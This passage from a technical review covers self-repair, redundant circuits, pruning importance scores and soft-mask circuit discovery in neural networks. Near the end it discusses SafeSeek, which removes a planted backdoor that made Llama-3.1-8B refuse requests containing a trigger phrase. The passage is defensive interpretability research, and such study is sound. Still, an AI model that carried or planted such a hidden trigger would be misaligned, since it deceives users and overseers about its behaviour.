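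Joint effects were not fully additive despite the straight-line rule. In models with two core neurons, disturbing both by a small amount changed the later components by more than the sum of the separate changes. Ahmad and colleagues explain that when they disturb only one core neuron, the other still carries part of the signal. The lines also curved under very strong interventions.

Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they examined to LayerNorm-type rescaling, compared with Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two results need not conflict, because swapping a neuron between two similar prompts changes the length of the residual stream less than replacing a whole head with unrelated content. Ahmad and colleagues also tested only one kind of question and chose components whose weights link them to words for truth and falsity, so their results do not establish that all self-repair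 works this way.

### Larger models repair less of the damage

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) measures how self-repair changes with size in six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. On the two-names task, it zeroes the heads that retrieve the right name and compares their lost direct contribution with the fall in the logit difference.

When a removal took away a contribution of 0.5 logits, the smallest model recovered all of it and ended slightly above its original score, while the largest model's score still fell by about 0.38 logits. A major reason for the difference was copy suppression, in which certain heads lower the logit of a name that earlier heads have promoted. These heads subtracted about 1.1 logits in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest, so a removal could undo much less suppression in the largest model.

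In a second experiment, Gupta and colleagues held particular heads at their normal outputs so that those heads could not respond. The table shows how much the logit difference fell in three of the six models, and a negative number means it rose.

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Free response | Backup heads held | Backup and suppression heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
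| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the 410M model, most of the repair comes from released suppression. The 12B model loses more overall, but its backup heads still prevent about 0.30 logits of damage. With both groups held fixed, the 2.8B model loses twice the direct contribution that was removed, so the removed heads must also have supported the answer through other components.

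The compensation was also more spread out in the largest model. One head was enough to cover 90% of the positive response at 1 billion parameters, but 34 were needed at 12 billion. A larger model can therefore be more sensitive to a removal and also have backup heads that are harder to list. Gupta and colleagues found a similar trend in the OPT family, but they tested only one capability, and the change with size was not perfectly smooth. Their result is a reason not to assume that a removal tested on a small model will have the same effect on a large one.

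### Several circuits can pass the same test

Redundancy also means that a search can find a working circuit without finding the only one. In a very small network, it is possible to check every subcircuit. Suppose the inputs x and y are each 0 or 1, and the network has to compute XOR, answering 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It has four neurons:

- h₁ = max(0, x + y)
- h₂ = max(0, x + y − 1)
- h₃ = max(0, x − y)
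- h₄ = max(0, y − x)

The network outputs 1 if h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ + h₄ is greater than 0.5. Keeping or zeroing each neuron gives 16 subcircuits, and 6 of them give the correct output for all four possible inputs. The two smallest are {h₁, h₂} and {h₃, h₄}, which have no neuron in common. The first counts the inputs that are on and cancels the result if there are two, while the second detects a difference between the inputs in either direction.

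In this network, removing h₁ and h₂ together is harmless, but removing h₂ alone produces a wrong answer on (1, 1), because nothing cancels the 2 from h₁. Removing any other neuron alone changes no answers. A researcher who tested only single removals would wrongly conclude that h₂ is the only essential neuron.

Trained networks can be just as ambiguous. In a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, trained on XOR, several sets of neurons reproduce every answer, and many of them do not contain one another. Testing the best two on noisy inputs and on inputs far outside the training range did not settle which was the better explanation. Makou and colleagues report that Méloux and others had earlier enumerated every candidate explanation in toy models and found that different circuits, and different interpretations of them, could satisfy the field's usual criteria at the same time.

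Makou and colleagues found similar ambiguity in language models. They used greedy search to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, for a task that requires copying a token from earlier in a sequence. They varied how common the tokens were and repeated each search three times. The circuits differed in their connections, but those found with common tokens also worked on rare ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most of the circuits retained at least 99% of a circuit's performance.

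These circuits share a core, which makes them less ambiguous than the XOR example, where the two smallest solutions do not overlap. Deleting the core might disable every version, while deleting only the connections specific to one version could leave the others working. Makou and colleagues also found that keeping all the outgoing connections of a circuit's components, instead of only the selected ones, could raise its accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit can therefore appear sufficient because the test restored connections that the search had excluded.

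### Looking for what can take over

As the OR example shows, removing a circuit's parts one at a time cannot establish that a behaviour depends only on those parts. To test this, the researcher has to remove the whole circuit at once. If the behaviour survives, it does not depend only on those parts.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for the parts that carry a behaviour after it survives a removal. It removes a known set of components and finds others whose removal has become more damaging. In the OR example, removing b has no effect while a is present but lowers the output by 1 once a is gone, so the method identifies b as a backup. In a plain sum, removing b has the same effect whether or not a is present. The method needs a starting set, and its results depend on that set.

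Some behaviours appear to lack a strong backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identified circuits in four models for distinguishing living from non-living things, removed them, and searched again with EAP-IG. The new circuits could barely reproduce the original behaviour. This is stronger evidence that no strong backup exists than a high faithfulness score would be, but the study notes that a backup could be spread over many connections or appear only with other prompts. The search also relied on gradients, so if two interchangeable backups remained, they would form a new OR gate and the search could miss both.

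## Do importance scores pick the right parts to prune?

Engineers have used gradients and curvature to choose which parts of a network to prune since the late 1980s. They remove many components at once, so adding up the effects of removing each one alone can easily mislead them. They usually test their choice by deleting the lowest-scoring parts and checking how well the remaining network works. However, many also adjust or retrain the remaining weights, so good performance after pruning does not prove that the deleted parts contributed nothing.

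### The first gradient score

In 1988, Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, defined the relevance of a unit (an input or a neuron) as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. Measuring this takes a full pass through the training data for every unit. To avoid that, they multiplied each unit's output by a gate α, which plays the same role as the multiplier m in a mask, and used the slope of the error E with the gate fully open:

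E(α = 0) − E(α = 1) ≈ −∂E/∂α

This is the straight-line estimate of the effect of setting the unit to zero. It leaves out curvature and interactions between units. In a small network that needed only one of its four inputs, removing that input raised the error by 5.36 on average, while the estimated increase was 0.46. The input still ranked far above the other three by this estimate, and their real effects were close to zero.

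The ranking also depended on the error measure. Suppose the correct output is 1 and a single unit supplies the network's whole output of 0.9. Removing the unit raises the squared error from 0.01 to 1, but the slope gives an estimated increase of only 0.18, because squared error is almost flat when the answer is nearly right. With absolute error, the estimated and real increases are both 0.9.

Mozer and Smolensky found that this flatness could reverse a ranking. In one of their networks, one neuron handled 15 of the 16 possible inputs and another handled the single exception. The two neurons scored 1.49 and 0.17 with absolute error, but 0.029 and 0.033 with squared error, which ranked the exception neuron higher. They therefore scored neurons with absolute error, though they trained their networks on squared error.

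One pruning procedure removes the lowest-scoring unit, retrains the network, recalculates the scores and repeats. On a task with seven inputs, where either of two pairs of inputs was enough to solve the task, this procedure ended with a sufficient pair in all 100 runs. Random removal would do so 9.5% of the time.

### Optimal Brain Damage

Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, scored individual weights in networks that had finished training. At a minimum of the training error, the slope with respect to every weight is zero, so a first-order estimate predicts that no deletion matters. They therefore used the next term of the Taylor series. If each weight uᵢ changes by δuᵢ, the error changes by approximately

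δE ≈ Σ gᵢδuᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢδuᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼδuᵢδuⱼ

where gᵢ is the slope, each h is a second derivative, and the last sum covers all pairs of different weights. The first sum is zero at the minimum. Le Cun and colleagues also dropped the last sum, because a network with 2,600 weights already has about 6.5 million second derivatives. Deleting weight k means δuₖ = −uₖ, which leaves a score, or saliency, of

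sₖ = ½hₖₖuₖ²

A weight's saliency approximates the damage from deleting that weight while the others stay as they are. The predicted damage from deleting several weights is the sum of their saliencies, which leaves out every interaction between the weights.

They tested the prediction on a network that read handwritten zip codes and had 2,578 adjustable parameters. The sum matched the real error until they had deleted about 800 parameters, or 30%. Beyond that, the real error was higher than predicted, which they attributed to the interactions and higher-order terms missing from the sum. When they retrained the network after pruning, they could delete about 1,500 parameters, or 60%, with almost no loss of performance.

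### Optimal Brain Surgeon

In *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, Hassibi and Stork kept the interactions between weights and let the other weights adjust when one was removed. They chose the weight changes δw that minimize the estimated increase in loss, ½δwᵀHδw, while setting weight q to zero (δw_q = −w_q). Here H is the full matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

The standard method for such a problem adds a term λ(δw_q + w_q) to the damage and sets the derivative to zero. This gives Hδw = −λe_q, where e_q is a vector with a 1 in position q and zeros elsewhere, so δw = −λH⁻¹e_q. The requirement that δw_q = −w_q then fixes λ at w_q/[H⁻¹]_qq. Substituting this into the damage gives the score:

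L_q = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq)

For example, suppose two weights both equal 1, each has a curvature of 1, and their cross term is 0.9. This happens when a network adds two inputs with a correlation of 0.9.

| Change | Increase in error |
|---|---|
| Remove either weight, leave the other at 1 | 0.5 |
| Predicted for removing both, by adding saliencies | 1.0 |
| Really remove both | ½(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9) = 1.9 |
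| Remove one and raise the other to 1.9 | 0.095 |

The last figure follows from the formula, because each diagonal entry of H⁻¹ is 1/0.19 and the score is therefore 0.19/2. The remaining weight can almost replace the deleted one because the two inputs carry nearly the same information. But after it has been adjusted to do so, deleting it increases the loss by another 1.805. A score computed before the first deletion would badly underestimate this increase, so Hassibi and Stork recalculated all scores after every deletion.

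The original network used both inputs equally. The saliency of 0.5 measures what it loses when one weight is removed, while the score of 0.095 measures what it loses after the other weight has changed to compensate. A low score of the second kind shows that the network can do without a weight after adjustment, but the original network may still have been using it. The same applies to pruning experiments with retraining. This compensation changes the weights and so produces a different network, whereas self-repair leaves them unchanged.

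Retraining cannot always repair a bad pruning choice. Hassibi and Stork showed this with a nine-weight network trained on XOR. Deleting either the smallest weight or the weight with the lowest Optimal Brain Damage score left a network that could not solve the task even after retraining. Their own method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, deleted a third weight and adjusted the others, and the error stayed at zero. From other starting points, the simpler methods sometimes chose correctly, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon did so every time. The cross terms were large in every problem they examined.

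### Attention heads

In 2019, Michel and colleagues revived the slope as a score for attention heads and found it crucial to average its absolute value. The mathematics of *Optimal Brain Damage* suggests why. Scaling a head's output is equivalent to scaling its output weights, which training has already adjusted to minimise the average loss. The signed slope should therefore average close to zero for every head, but the average of its absolute value can be well above zero.

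Michel and colleagues removed heads in steps of 10%, starting with the lowest-scoring, without retraining. They could remove 20% of the heads from their translation model and 40% from BERT, an early Google language model, without noticeable harm. Performance dropped sharply when they removed more.

They also tried removing heads in order of the measured effect of removing each one alone, but the gradient order gave better results. Most of the measured effects were too small to distinguish from chance, so much of the order based on them was probably noise. That order also began with the heads whose removal seemed to help, although removing them together may do harm. A score can therefore guide joint removal better than measured single effects do, even if it estimates single removals less accurately.

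*Entropy Meets Importance* proves that removing a set of heads increases the loss by at most the sum of their importance scores plus a quadratic term. But the quadratic term can be larger than the sum. In an OR combination, for example, both slopes are zero, so the quadratic term has to account for the entire increase in loss from removing both heads.

### At what sparsity do the scores fail?

Two common methods for pruning language models are based on the second-order scores. Wanda multiplies a weight's size by the typical size of its input. The square of this product is the Optimal Brain Damage saliency when the loss is the error in one layer's output. SparseGPT also uses the cross terms between weights and adjusts the remaining weights, as Optimal Brain Surgeon does. Both methods score the weights of a trained model using a small sample of text.

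*Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that such methods remain effective when they remove 50% to 60% of the weights but degrade sharply beyond that. A common explanation is that the scores are based on each layer's own output, so errors build up from layer to layer. The table shows the results for LLaMA-2-7B, a Meta model from 2023. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The intact model has a perplexity of 5.5.

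| Weights removed | Wanda | SparseGPT | Gradual pruning (ETAPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 77 | 28 | 11 |
| 80% | 2,226 | 119 | 14 |
| 90% | 6,477 | 1,369 | 21 |

ETAPS, the paper's own method, removes weights in 32 stages and trains a small set of adjustments after each one. It scores weights for the next stage by multiplying each weight's size by its average absolute gradient in the partly pruned model. ETAPS trains on 32,768 sequences of text, while Wanda and SparseGPT use 128, so the table exaggerates the benefit of pruning gradually.

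A fairer comparison gives every method the same amount of training. After Randrianantenaina and colleagues fully retrained the 90% Wanda model, its perplexity fell from 6,477 to 31, still well above 21. The initial choice of weights still mattered. With 99% of the weights removed, a retraining method that can change which weights are zero reached a perplexity of 92 when it started from SparseGPT's choice and 160 from Wanda's, compared with 46 for ETAPS.

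Recalculating scores also helps in pruning whole layers. *One Shot vs. Iterative* (2025) defines one-shot pruning as a single round of scoring, removal and retraining, and iterative pruning as repeated rounds, which take more computing time. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) removed a quarter of a model's layers without retraining and compared scoring once with rescoring during pruning. Rescoring gave the best results overall, although scoring once was slightly better on two benchmarks.

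*Prune&Comp* (2025) points out that rescoring relies on a model that earlier removals have damaged. It therefore compensates for the damage after each removal, before scoring the remaining layers.

### Abilities lost behind a good average

Average loss can be a poor measure of what a pruned model can still do. When Le Cun and colleagues removed a whole layer from a digit-reading network, its training error rose tenfold, but it misclassified slightly fewer test digits.

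Pruning can damage a language model's abilities more than one would expect from the increase in its loss. At 90% sparsity, ETAPS undid about four-fifths of the increase in average loss that Wanda caused in LLaMA-2-7B. But average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 60.2% for the intact model, 32.6% with Wanda and 38.8% with ETAPS, so ETAPS recovered less than a quarter of the lost accuracy.

In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a case in which one pruning method gave lower loss but another preserved more ability. They measured how much removing each attention head raised the loss on reasoning problems, then protected the weights in the most important heads. The table compares this approach with Wanda on Llama-3-8B with 20% of the weights removed.

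| Method | Perplexity | Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 6.2 | 81.1% | 79.5% |
| Wanda | 8.7 | 43.9% | 72.1% |
| Measured head removal | 9.6 | 70.8% | 65.4% |

Someone who looked only at perplexity would choose Wanda and lose almost half of the model's accuracy on science questions. The mathematics scores are harder to interpret. Wanda's model scored only 59.5% with 10% of its weights removed, and apparently improved when more were removed. Sheth and colleagues counted an answer only if the last line had the required format, so some of the differences may reflect formatting rather than reasoning. At 50% sparsity, both methods left the model almost unable to answer the mathematics problems.

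Exact measurements also give a poor ranking if the metric is wrong. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, scored attention heads in four models by replacing each head's output with its mean. One ranking used the increase in loss on the final answer, and the other used the increase in loss on the reasoning written before it. The reasoning usually states the answer already, so the final answer is easy to predict and its loss stays close to zero whatever the head contributes. In two of the models, a single head accounted for at least 96% of the total importance on the final-answer metric, which left the other heads in almost arbitrary order.

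Mishra then pruned heads until accuracy on school mathematics fell to about half. Even with the better ranking, this required removing only 12% to 15% of the heads. At that level of pruning, ranking by the loss on the final answer lowered accuracy by another 27.6 and 32.2 percentage points in the two 1.5-billion-parameter models. Results for the two 7-billion-parameter models varied too much between runs to show which ranking was better. Both rankings approximated the effect of replacing head outputs with their means, whereas the pruning set them to zero.

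According to the study's abstract, perplexity barely moved while accuracy collapsed, but the study's figures for the smaller models do not support this. In one of them, the average loss on reasoning tokens was 3.18 higher with the poorer ranking than with the better one, which makes perplexity 24 times as high. The clearest disagreement between loss and accuracy came from a 7-billion-parameter model with only three runs. The science results of Sheth and colleagues are better evidence that a model can lose an ability even when its perplexity is similar.

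### Rankings of small and large components

Components can also be too small to rank reliably. Mishra removed groups of 100 neurons from one of the smaller models and compared each group's effect on the loss with the sum of the effects of removing its neurons separately. Removing the group raised the loss in 45 of 50 cases, but the separate effects added up to a decrease in all 50, typically about ten times the size of the group's effect.

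Mishra attributes this to the effects of individual neurons cancelling out, but cancellation would make their sum small, and here the sum was much too large. The median effect of one neuron was 0.000024, well below the 0.0001 that rounding errors could produce. A slight bias in each measurement, added up over 100 measurements, could explain the result without any interaction between neurons.

Single-neuron scores from two halves of the data had a rank correlation of 0.06, compared with 0.78 for groups of 100 neurons. Gradient estimates for neurons had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the measured effects of removal, but these effects are so small that some of the disagreement may come from measurement error.

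In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) scored every attention head and MLP block in Llama-3.1-8B by how accurately its direct contribution to the output would answer questions about medical terms. Zeroing the 20 top-scoring components together reduced the model's accuracy at choosing the right definition from 76% to 20%, the level expected from guessing. Zeroing random components lowered it much less.

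On a second task, deciding whether a word was medical jargon, removing components by rank and removing them at random had similar effects. Keng and Sun infer that many components share this task. But the intact model scored only 59%, against 50% for guessing, so any removal had little room to lower accuracy. Their importance score also omits a component's effects through later layers.

### Selection, removal and retraining in SPAR

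Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SPAR*, pruned π0.5, the robot-control model in which attribution patching had failed, and then repaired it extensively. To choose what to remove, they trained soft masks over the residual-stream dimensions and MLP neurons of its language model for 6,000 steps, while also updating the model's weights. They then deleted everything whose multiplier was below 0.5 and fine-tuned the smaller model for 24,000 steps. Finally, they trained the part that controls movement with reinforcement learning, rewarding completed tasks in simulation.

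In the most heavily pruned version, the language model shrank from 2.34 billion parameters to 0.09 billion. The table shows how often the robot completed its task in the standard benchmark, LIBERO, and in LIBERO-Plus, which varies conditions such as camera position, lighting and wording.

| Stage | Standard tasks | Altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.8% | 84.0% |
| Pruned and fine-tuned | 84.6% | 47.5% |
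| After reinforcement learning | 93.5% | 56.8% |

The repaired model scored 3 percentage points below the original on the standard tasks, but 27 points below on the altered tasks. When only the wording of the instructions changed, it succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 86% for the original. The retraining restored the behaviour it rewarded much better than it restored the model's ability to cope with changes.

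Zheng and colleagues do not report the model's success rate immediately after the deletion or compare their selection with a random one. Their results therefore show how much of the task a small network can relearn, but not whether the masks found the parts the original model used. Even a test immediately after the deletion would not fully answer that question, because the weights had been adapting to the masks for 6,000 steps.

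## Do circuits found with soft masks survive rounding?

After training masks for their robot model, Zheng and colleagues deleted every part whose multiplier was below 0.5. Any search that uses a soft mask to find a circuit ends with a similar rounding step. Rounding changes the network, so a mask that reproduced the model's behaviour before rounding may not do so afterwards. The rounding gap, which some papers call the discretization gap, is the loss with the rounded mask minus the loss with the soft mask on the same prompts.

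### A perfect soft mask with no matching circuit

Suppose a network has one part, which contributes 2 to the output, and the target output is 1. If a soft mask multiplies that contribution by m, the squared-error loss is (2m − 1)². The best soft mask is m = 0.5, which has a loss of 0 because it halves the contribution rather than keeping or removing the part. Rounding m to 1 gives an output of 2, and rounding it to 0 gives an output of 0. Both have a loss of 1, so the rounding gap is 1 either way.

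Soft-mask methods usually add a penalty for keeping parts, but this does not solve the problem. Adding 0.4m to the loss only moves the best multiplier from 0.5 to 0.45, which weakens the part slightly but still leaves it between off (0) and on (1).

Sometimes rounding misses a good circuit. Suppose ten identical parts each contribute 1 to the output, the target output is 5, and every multiplier ends slightly above 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 keeps all ten parts, so the output is 10 and the squared error is 25. Keeping any five parts would give an error of 0.

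### Why random on-off masks favour corners

The false optimum disappears if the network always runs with the part fully on or fully off. Training can then adjust p, the probability that the part is switched on in each run. The loss is 1 whether the part is on or off, so the expected loss is p + (1 − p) = 1 for every p, including 0.5.

The same reasoning works for any number of parts that switch on and off independently. Hold every probability fixed except that of part i. Let Aᵢ be the average loss when part i is on and Bᵢ the average loss when it is off, with the other parts still varying at random. The expected loss is

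pᵢAᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)Bᵢ

This is a straight line in pᵢ, so it is lowest at 0 or 1, and moving pᵢ to that end cannot increase the expected loss. Repeating this for each part in turn gives a mask of zeros and ones that is at least as good as the original probabilities, so the expected loss always has a minimum at a corner of the cube. A penalty on the expected number of parts is also a straight line in each probability, so the argument still holds when one is added.

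Training can still end at a bad corner. Suppose the loss is 0 if parts a and b are both on and 1 otherwise, with a penalty of 0.1 for each part kept. Keeping both gives a total of 0.2, and keeping neither gives 1. If both probabilities start at 0.05, switching on a helps only in the 5% of runs that include b, so it lowers the expected loss by 0.05, less than the penalty of 0.1. The same is true of b, so gradient descent lowers both probabilities to 0. The resulting mask has no rounding gap, but it misses the circuit, much as masks can miss OR connections. Starting both probabilities near 1 would avoid this.

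### Getting a gradient from an on-off choice

Gradient descent relies on how the loss responds to a small change in each multiplier, but a multiplier that can only be on or off can't change by a small amount. Calculating Aᵢ and Bᵢ exactly would mean running the network on an enormous number of masks, so researchers use several approximations, which differ in how much of the false optimum they remove.

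An annealed sigmoid keeps the mask soft but gradually makes it steeper. The multiplier is sigmoid(z/T), where training adjusts z and the researcher lowers the temperature T. At z = 0.4, the multiplier is 0.60 when T = 1 and 0.98 when T = 0.1. In the one-part example, however, z = 0 gives a multiplier of 0.5 at every temperature, so the false optimum never disappears. It only becomes harder to stay there, because small changes in z have a larger effect. When T = 0.01, a step from z = 0 to 0.05 moves the multiplier from 0.5 to 0.99.

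Hard concrete gates add noise and make exact zeros and ones possible. For each gate, training learns a number, log α, and each run does the following:

1. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1.
2. Calculate s = sigmoid((log(u/(1 − u)) + log α)/β), where β is usually about 0.66.
3. Stretch the result to 1.2s − 0.1, which can lie anywhere between −0.1 and 1.1.
4. Replace negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1.

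When log α is 0, the gate is exactly 0 in 17% of runs, exactly 1 in 17%, and in between in 66%. When log α is 5, the gate is exactly 1 in 97% of runs. The intermediate values supply a gradient, but they also preserve part of the false optimum. In the one-part example, the expected loss is about 0.6 when log α is 0 and close to 1 when log α is far from 0 in either direction. Training would therefore still move log α toward 0, and rounding the gate would then raise the loss from about 0.6 to 1.

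Training with a straight-through gradient rounds the multiplier on every forward pass but ignores the rounding on the backward pass. The network never runs with a partly open gate, so training and testing use the same kind of mask. The gradient is only approximate, though. In the one-part example, suppose m is 0.6 and the learning rate is 0.05. The rounded gate is on, where the slope of the loss is 4, so the update lowers m to 0.4. This turns the gate off, where the slope is −4, so the next update returns m to 0.6. The multiplier can keep switching indefinitely, so whether the part is kept depends on when training stops.

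Li and Janson searched for circuits with uniform gradient sampling, which instead estimates the effect of switching a part fully on or off. The method draws a multiplier m uniformly between 0 and 1 and uses the slope of the loss there to estimate the difference between the loss with the part on and the loss with it off. Like integrated gradients for a single component, it relies on the average slope over that range. In the one-part example, the slope is 8m − 4, which averages to 0, correctly indicating that on and off are equally good.

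Individual estimates in this example range from −4 to 4, so the method needs many samples. The method also varies the other parts at random, which lets it account for combinations. Giving several parts intermediate values in the same run saves computation, but the estimate is then no longer exact, because each part's slope depends on the others' values.

### What circuit studies report

Two studies from 2024 established the main approaches. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues) trained hard concrete gates on the connections of GPT-2 and of a 13-billion-parameter model. *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues) introduced DiscoGP, which masks both connections and individual weights and rounds with a straight-through gradient. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) also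 used hard concrete gates, applying them to whole blocks, heads and neurons at once. SafeSeek (Yu and colleagues) and *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* both round during training.

| Study | Multipliers in training | How they become 0 or 1 | Score with a soft mask | Score with the rounded mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhaskar and colleagues | Anywhere from 0 to 1 | Threshold chosen after training | Not reported | KL divergence of 0.25 from GPT-2 on two names |
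| Haider and colleagues | Anywhere from 0 to 1 | Fixed rule after training | Not reported | KL divergence of 0.47 from GPT-2 on two names |
| Yu, Niu and colleagues (DiscoGP) | 0 or 1, with noise | Threshold of 0.5 on every pass | Not reported | 100% accuracy on two names |
| Yu and colleagues (SafeSeek) | 0 or 1 | Threshold, such as 0.5, on every pass | Not reported | Backdoor success falls from 100% to 0.4% after removal |
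| *Weight-sparse transformers* | 0 or 1 | Step function on every pass | Not reported | Circuits meet a target loss of 0.15 |

None of these studies scores the same mask before and after rounding, so nobody has measured the rounding gap in these circuits. For the first two, measuring it would take one more evaluation of a mask the researchers already had. The last three never run the network with a soft mask during training, so they have no soft score.

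The published scores are still informative because they come from rounded circuits. KL divergence cannot be negative, so if the rounded circuit's divergence is 0.25, rounding added at most 0.25. The greedy search ACDC found a circuit with a divergence of 0.92 at the same share of connections removed, so even if rounding made the first circuit worse, that circuit still had the lower divergence.

### Rounding after training

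Bhaskar and colleagues choose the threshold so that the fraction of gates kept open equals the average of all the multipliers. If the average is 0.04, for example, they keep the top 4% of gates. The threshold usually falls between 0.2 and 0.8.

This rule would solve the example with ten identical parts. The average multiplier is about 0.5, so the rule keeps five parts and the output is correct. The rule preserves the sum of the multipliers, which works well if the partly open parts do similar things. It cannot help when a single part must run at half strength, as in the first example.

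Each connection in Edge Pruning also has two gates, one for the connection itself and one for the component that sends the signal. The product of the two gates sets the connection's strength. Bhaskar and colleagues added the second gate because it was hard to reach very small circuits by training connection gates alone. If both gates are 0.7, the connection has 0.49 of its full strength during training, but rounding each gate at a threshold of 0.5 opens the connection fully.

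The largest test of Edge Pruning used CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.87 million connections, on true-or-false expressions such as "(True and False) or True". With instructions in the prompt, a circuit of 1,041 connections answered 79.25% correctly, compared with 82% for the full model. With worked examples instead, a circuit of 1,464 connections scored 87.25%, compared with 89.25%. Unless the soft masks did better than the full model, rounding lowered accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. A mask can evidently find a tiny circuit that still works after rounding, even in a fairly large model.

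A soft-mask search can find different circuits when it starts from different random points. Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the search on three GPT-2 tasks from 12 random starting points. The circuits were similar in size and faithfulness, but the Jaccard overlap between pairs was only about 0.4 to 0.7, depending on the task. If a circuit survives rounding, that shows it works, but many other circuits may work about as well.

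Haider and colleagues round with a formula. They keep a part if

log α > β log(0.1/1.1)

With their value of β, the right-hand side is about −1.58. When log α equals that value, the noisy gate is exactly 0 in half of all runs, so the rule keeps any part whose gate is above 0 in more than half of runs. This can greatly strengthen a weak part. If log α is −1, the typical value of the gate is only 0.12, but the rule rounds it to 1. A threshold of 0.5 on the typical value would delete that part.

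The circuits found by Haider and colleagues nevertheless performed well. On the two-names task in GPT-2, one circuit with half of the MLP blocks and three-quarters of the attention heads removed chose the right name 95.8% of the time. But accuracy is a weak test of whether a circuit behaves like the full model. This circuit's logit difference was 5.0, compared with 3.6 for a circuit from Edge Pruning on the same task, and its KL divergence was nearly three times as high. The masks were trained partly to favour the right answer over the wrong one by a set margin, which rewards keeping parts that exaggerate the model's preference.

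They also found that circuits keep working well as the penalty on size increases, until performance drops sharply. The drop could occur because too few parts remain to do the task, or because a strong penalty leaves many gates partly open, so rounding changes them a lot. A soft score on each side of the drop would distinguish the two explanations.

Haider and colleagues replace the outputs of removed components with values from contrasting prompts because they suspect that, with zeros or averages, mask training may construct a solution the network does not normally use. Contrasting prompts make such a solution harder to construct but do not rule it out, because training still searches over a vast number of subsets of components.

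### Rounding during training

DiscoGP's masks are close to the random on-off masks described above. It adds noise to each learned number and opens the gate if the result is above a threshold. For example, a gate with a learned value of 1 is open in 73% of runs. The network always receives zeros and ones, so rescaling a part offers no advantage. However, the straight-through gradient only approximates the slope of the expected loss, so training may not minimize that loss.

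The final circuit can still differ from the ones in training. If many gates are open 73% of the time, training optimizes the average performance of many random circuits, but the researcher ends up with just one. Its performance matches that average only when most gates' probabilities of being open are near 0 or 1.

Yu, Niu and colleagues also train the mask so that the model fails without the circuit. On the two-names task, their circuit kept 1.8% of the weights and 2.0% of the connections. It answered every test question correctly, while the model without it scored 49.2%, about the same as guessing. Testing the model without the circuit as well gives better evidence that the circuit is complete than testing the circuit alone.

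On grammatical agreement, however, the model without the circuit scored only 26%. If the model is choosing between two words, a score well below 50% means that it still has information about the answer but now uses it to choose the wrong word. Yu, Niu and colleagues also replace removed outputs with zeros, which can cause damage unrelated to the task.

SafeSeek comes closest to comparing soft and rounded training. Yu and colleagues round masks during training to avoid a mismatch with testing. They also trained one version without the straight-through gradient to show the gradient's importance. The table shows the results of trying to remove a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B refuse requests containing a trigger phrase.

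| Model | Neurons removed | Backdoor success | School mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the backdoor | 0 | 100% | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| Mask rounded during training | 0.42% | 0% | 72.0% | 67.2% |
| Mask not rounded during training | 0.10% | 0% | 0% | 25.9% |

Both masks stop the backdoor, but the second does so by destroying the model. Its accuracy on general knowledge questions falls to about the level of guessing among four answers. Measured only by backdoor success, the two masks would look equally good.

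The comparison does not measure the rounding gap, because the two masks come from separate training runs. Yu and colleagues attribute the result to a failure of training, which the gates' starting values could explain. The study's appendix gives each gate an initial value of 0.2, which the sigmoid turns into about 0.55. Rounding raises this to 1, so every gate starts fully open and the model works normally. Without rounding, every neuron would start at about 55% of its normal strength, and the damage would build up from layer to layer. If the run without rounding used the same starting values, the model may have been broken before the mask learned anything.

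SafeSeek trains two masks, one that defines a clean network without the backdoor and one that defines a small circuit that can carry out the backdoor by itself. For the refusal backdoor in the Llama model, the first mask deletes 0.42% of the neurons and the second keeps 1.7%. Yu and colleagues report that 1.70% of all neurons are in both the clean network and the backdoor circuit. They read this small overlap as evidence that the backdoor is separate from the model's normal abilities.

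The figures imply nearly the opposite, because if the backdoor circuit contains 1.7% of the neurons and 1.70% of the neurons are in both that circuit and the clean network, the clean network still contains almost the entire circuit. The neurons whose deletion stops the backdoor are therefore mostly different from those that can produce it alone. Both results can be true, since a component's effect depends on which other components are present. But they do not support the claim that a single small circuit is both necessary and sufficient for the backdoor.

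*Weight-sparse transformers* avoids soft values in both model training and the circuit search. After every training update, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the circuit search, a step function makes each gate 0 or 1, and the backward pass uses the slope of a sigmoid instead of the step function's slope. The sigmoid's slope is largest near the threshold, so the search mainly adjusts gates with values close to it. For example, a gate with a learned value of 5 receives less than a thirtieth of the gradient it would at 0.

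This method produced circuits about 16 times smaller in weight-sparse models than in ordinary ones with a similar training loss. The researchers then removed by hand some unnecessary parts that the search had missed. In a circuit that counts nested brackets, they also removed redundant parts and rescaled the remaining ones to compensate, which the step function had prevented during the search. For example, if two parts each contribute 1, deleting the first and doubling the second keeps the total the same. The multipliers are then 0 and 2, so the circuit is no longer a subset of the original network. *Weight-sparse transformers* considers the redundancy in this case probably harmless but warns that merging parts this way can hide parts that do several jobs at once.

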